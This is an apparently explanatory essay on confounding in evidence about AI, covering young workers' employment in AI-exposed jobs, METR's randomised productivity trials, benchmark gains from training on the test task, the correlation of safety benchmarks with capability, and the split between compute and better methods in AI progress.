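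A single, lasting drop in relative hiring could therefore produce the whole trend. The trend rules out a brief shock followed by a full recovery in hiring, but it doesn't show what caused the drop. In this simple model, the gap would stop growing after four years, in late 2026. Continued growth through 2027 would suggest that the cause was getting stronger.

By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. By November 2022, it had fallen back to roughly its 2018–19 level, a decline that began well before either ChatGPT or the rise in interest rates. The researchers reply that the end of a pandemic boom should have returned relative employment only to its old level, but it has since fallen about another 17 points. That is a fair reply to the claim that the whole fall was a correction.

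Selection may also bias the estimate, because ADP's clients are not a representative sample of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and 13 in ADP's records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of that difference. Young people have probably lost ground in exposed white-collar jobs, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

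### Other evidence on young workers

Later studies seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different outcomes. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25. Their unemployment rate did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

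Using two comparison groups is a good way to remove the effect of a general downturn, which would affect them too. But Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four preceding years. If AI had been gradually reducing opportunities since 2023, some of its effect would already be in the baseline. Unemployment can also stay flat while graduates take worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the initial employment of new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

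Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among the young. It rose more because people were taking longer to find work; workers in these occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster. This agrees with the payroll data, where the gap comes from reduced hiring. A hiring slump with some other cause would produce the same pattern.

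The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This result is compatible with a real effect on a small group, such as workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. The ADP study also finds no widespread loss of jobs. Molly Kinder, who worked on an earlier version of the Yale analysis, told Fortune (2025) that it could show whether the house was on fire but could not "pick up a stove fire in the kitchen".

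The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen both among young graduates and among young workers without degrees, who are less exposed to AI, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weakness. The shared rise is good evidence of a cause that affects both groups, but this common argument goes too far, because that cause need not explain the whole rise among graduates. It is more useful to ask whether graduates fared worse than workers without degrees by more than the shared cause would predict.

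### Productivity and who chooses to use AI

Comparing people or firms that use AI with those that don't avoids relying on exposure scores, but it introduces self-selection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between firms promising but warn that firms choose whether to adopt AI. They cite evidence that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work also makes firms less willing to train beginners, as some economists believe, then adopters would hire fewer young people even if AI had no effect on hiring.

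Productivity is easier to study by experiment, because a researcher can randomly choose which tasks someone does with AI. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between keen and reluctant users could not distort the result.

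Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown is out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do, because the tools were from early 2025. The mistaken estimates matter more here, because surveys of how much time AI saves people depend on the same kind of judgement.

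METR began a second trial later in 2025 and described its problems in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. By then, some developers did not want to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates.

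Random assignment could balance only the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not affect the rest. Across all ten, AI would save 25% of the time. If the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up, even a perfectly randomised trial of the other five will show no time saved.

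## Claims about how capable or safe AI models are

A benchmark gives every AI model the same tasks, so it avoids the problem of withheld tasks that spoiled METR's second trial. But the models differ in many ways at once, because the company that builds a model chooses its size, data and training methods together. A higher score doesn't show which of these produced it, or how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmark.

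### Newer models and higher scores

When newer models outscore older ones, people usually conclude that the newer models are better at the underlying skill. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this on 56 base models from 2021 to mid-2024. Base models are trained to predict text but not trained further as chatbots. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths problems. Among models with the same pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used to train them to predict text), those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

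Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had done more "training on the test task", which means practising the kind of task in a benchmark without seeing its questions. Around late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining data, or choosing data by how much it raised benchmark scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats heavy training on the evaluated task as cheating, alongside leaked test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

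Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers could not compare models that had done equal amounts of this practice. Instead, they gave every model the same large amount of it before testing. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute, so the extra practice had not just brought every model to the same maximum score.

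Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, only some of the older models received the practice, and their scores rose by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, roughly the lead that newer models had held. The second changed the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model on the answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and in this format the newer models had almost no lead. When the same questions listed the options for the model to choose from, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead there from 7 points to less than 1.

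The inference therefore fails for MMLU. For a given amount of compute, newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not seem to know more. The gain on GSM8K is harder to dismiss, because practising hundreds of thousands of maths problems is a fairly normal way to get better at maths. The experiment shows where that gain came from and that older models could catch up with little extra training, but the gain may still be real. None of this measures how much of the progress since mid-2024 has the same source.

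The causal diagram in the paper's appendix shows training on the test task as a mediator, not as a common cause of a model's release date and its score, as the title suggests. Being newer leads to more practice, which raises the score. The researchers estimate that this route accounts for 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. They find no significant effect by any other route, although the margin of error for GSM8K is about 6 points either way. Removing the mediator is reasonable here because the question is whether anything else about newer models improved, but it would be a mistake if the question were whether newer models score higher.

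Another of the paper's comparisons is a clearer case of confounding. For the same compute, models trained on both Chinese and English text outscored models trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This gap also nearly vanished once every model had been given the same practice on test tasks, so the bilingual data probably didn't cause it. More likely, the developers who used bilingual data also tended to include more of this practice, which would make their overall approach a common cause of the bilingual data and the higher scores.

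### Rising safety scores

Developers also report rising scores on safety benchmarks, but their safety methods may not be the cause. A company with a growing budget can pay for both more safety work and a more capable model, and the added capability may raise the safety score by itself. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this could happen. They use the word "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

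They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. This score was the weighted combination of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths that differed most between models, and it captured 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). On the safety benchmarks selected below, a higher score always means a safer model.

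| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
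| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability, partly because some measures mix the two by construction. One example is the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the score also penalises wrong answers. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration error.

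Ren and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark mostly measures capability. That inference also rests on a correlation, so it is open to the same objection. The companies with the most capable chat models may also have done the most safety training, which could have produced some of the correlation. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also testing base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70 among base models, so most of the association does not seem to depend on that later training.

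A strong correlation with capability also doesn't rule out that safety methods worked. A correlation of 0.81 accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks on TruthfulQA, and safety methods could explain some of the rest. The direct test is to apply the method to a copy of a model and compare it with the original. Ren and colleagues consider holding the model constant a sound norm but say that researchers easily drop it once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability.

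The bias is reversed for sycophancy and jailbreaks. More capable models tended to do worse on these tests, so growth in capability could hide the effect of a safety method that worked, just as the AI assistant in the earlier example looked harmful when mostly novices used it. A developer whose jailbreak score stayed level while its models became more capable might have made real progress on safety.

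A good reply to the charge of safetywashing is that some safety properties may really improve with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this, as long as the benchmark measures the property it is supposed to measure. Capability is then one of the causes of the model's greater truthfulness, and it is a confounder only when someone credits the improvement to a safety method. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. They also point out that better scores on some safety properties need not mean less risk overall, because more capable models also know more that would help someone build a weapon.

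These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Ren and colleagues recommend checking benchmarks again as training techniques change, so the figures in the table may not hold for current models.

### Compute or better methods

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and training compute among base models. Compute has an effect of its own, but the correlation is partly confounded by rising investment, which pays for more chips, better data and researchers who find better training methods. Because all of these have grown together, the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the gain in capability is due to compute.

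Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by first placing 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much compute helps, and *b* is the contribution of everything else, which the researchers call algorithmic quality. A line fitted through models from different years would mix the two effects, because later models have both more compute and better methods. So the researchers estimated *k* only within families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in compute but share the same data and algorithms, so comparing them is a form of adjustment.

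The average value of *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added about 0.30 of that with no increase in compute. Crediting the whole rise to compute would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two. The estimated gain from better methods also means that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

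This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of four models each, and their results differ. Compute helped least in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the gain is attributed to better methods, which implies a 20-fold fall each year, compared with fourfold for Llama 2. Across the full range of estimates, better methods contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. Because *b* includes everything except compute, it would also rise if developers trained models more on test tasks.

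Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used an experiment to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. They trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because they chose the combinations, good data did not always come with a good design. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is a 44-fold reduction in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate. But the models were tiny, and the experiment did not cover the later stages of training. The test also consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions, so some of the benefit of newer data could come from practice at answering such questions.

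Patel and Han suspect that better designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. If so, better methods partly caused the growth in compute that they accompanied. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) raises the related difficulty that some methods help more in larger runs. In a made-up example, a new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. The extra benefit at the larger scale needs both the method and the compute, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

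Anthropic has better information about its own models than outside researchers do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate this figure. Those who do will probably give compute too much credit for the growth. Still, an upper limit on the compute used to train recent models is not enough to calculate compute's share of the growth, which also depends on how much compute earlier models used.

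Kaplan's article also compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss, and scored 127 and 142.5. The differences presumably came from something after pretraining, and Kaplan points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds. This is good evidence that pretraining does not explain all of the progress. However, it does not separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and either more compute or better methods can lower pretraining loss.

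The timing of progress is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning sped it up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. But those models arrived several months later, in about September, so part of the change may have had an earlier cause, as with the job losses that began before ChatGPT. The date may also be wrong. When Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

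Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods, so better methods partly mediate compute's effect. Ho and colleagues' *k* is an estimate of what a larger training run adds when the methods stay the same. It would understate what a company gains from more chips, because the company can also use them to find better methods.
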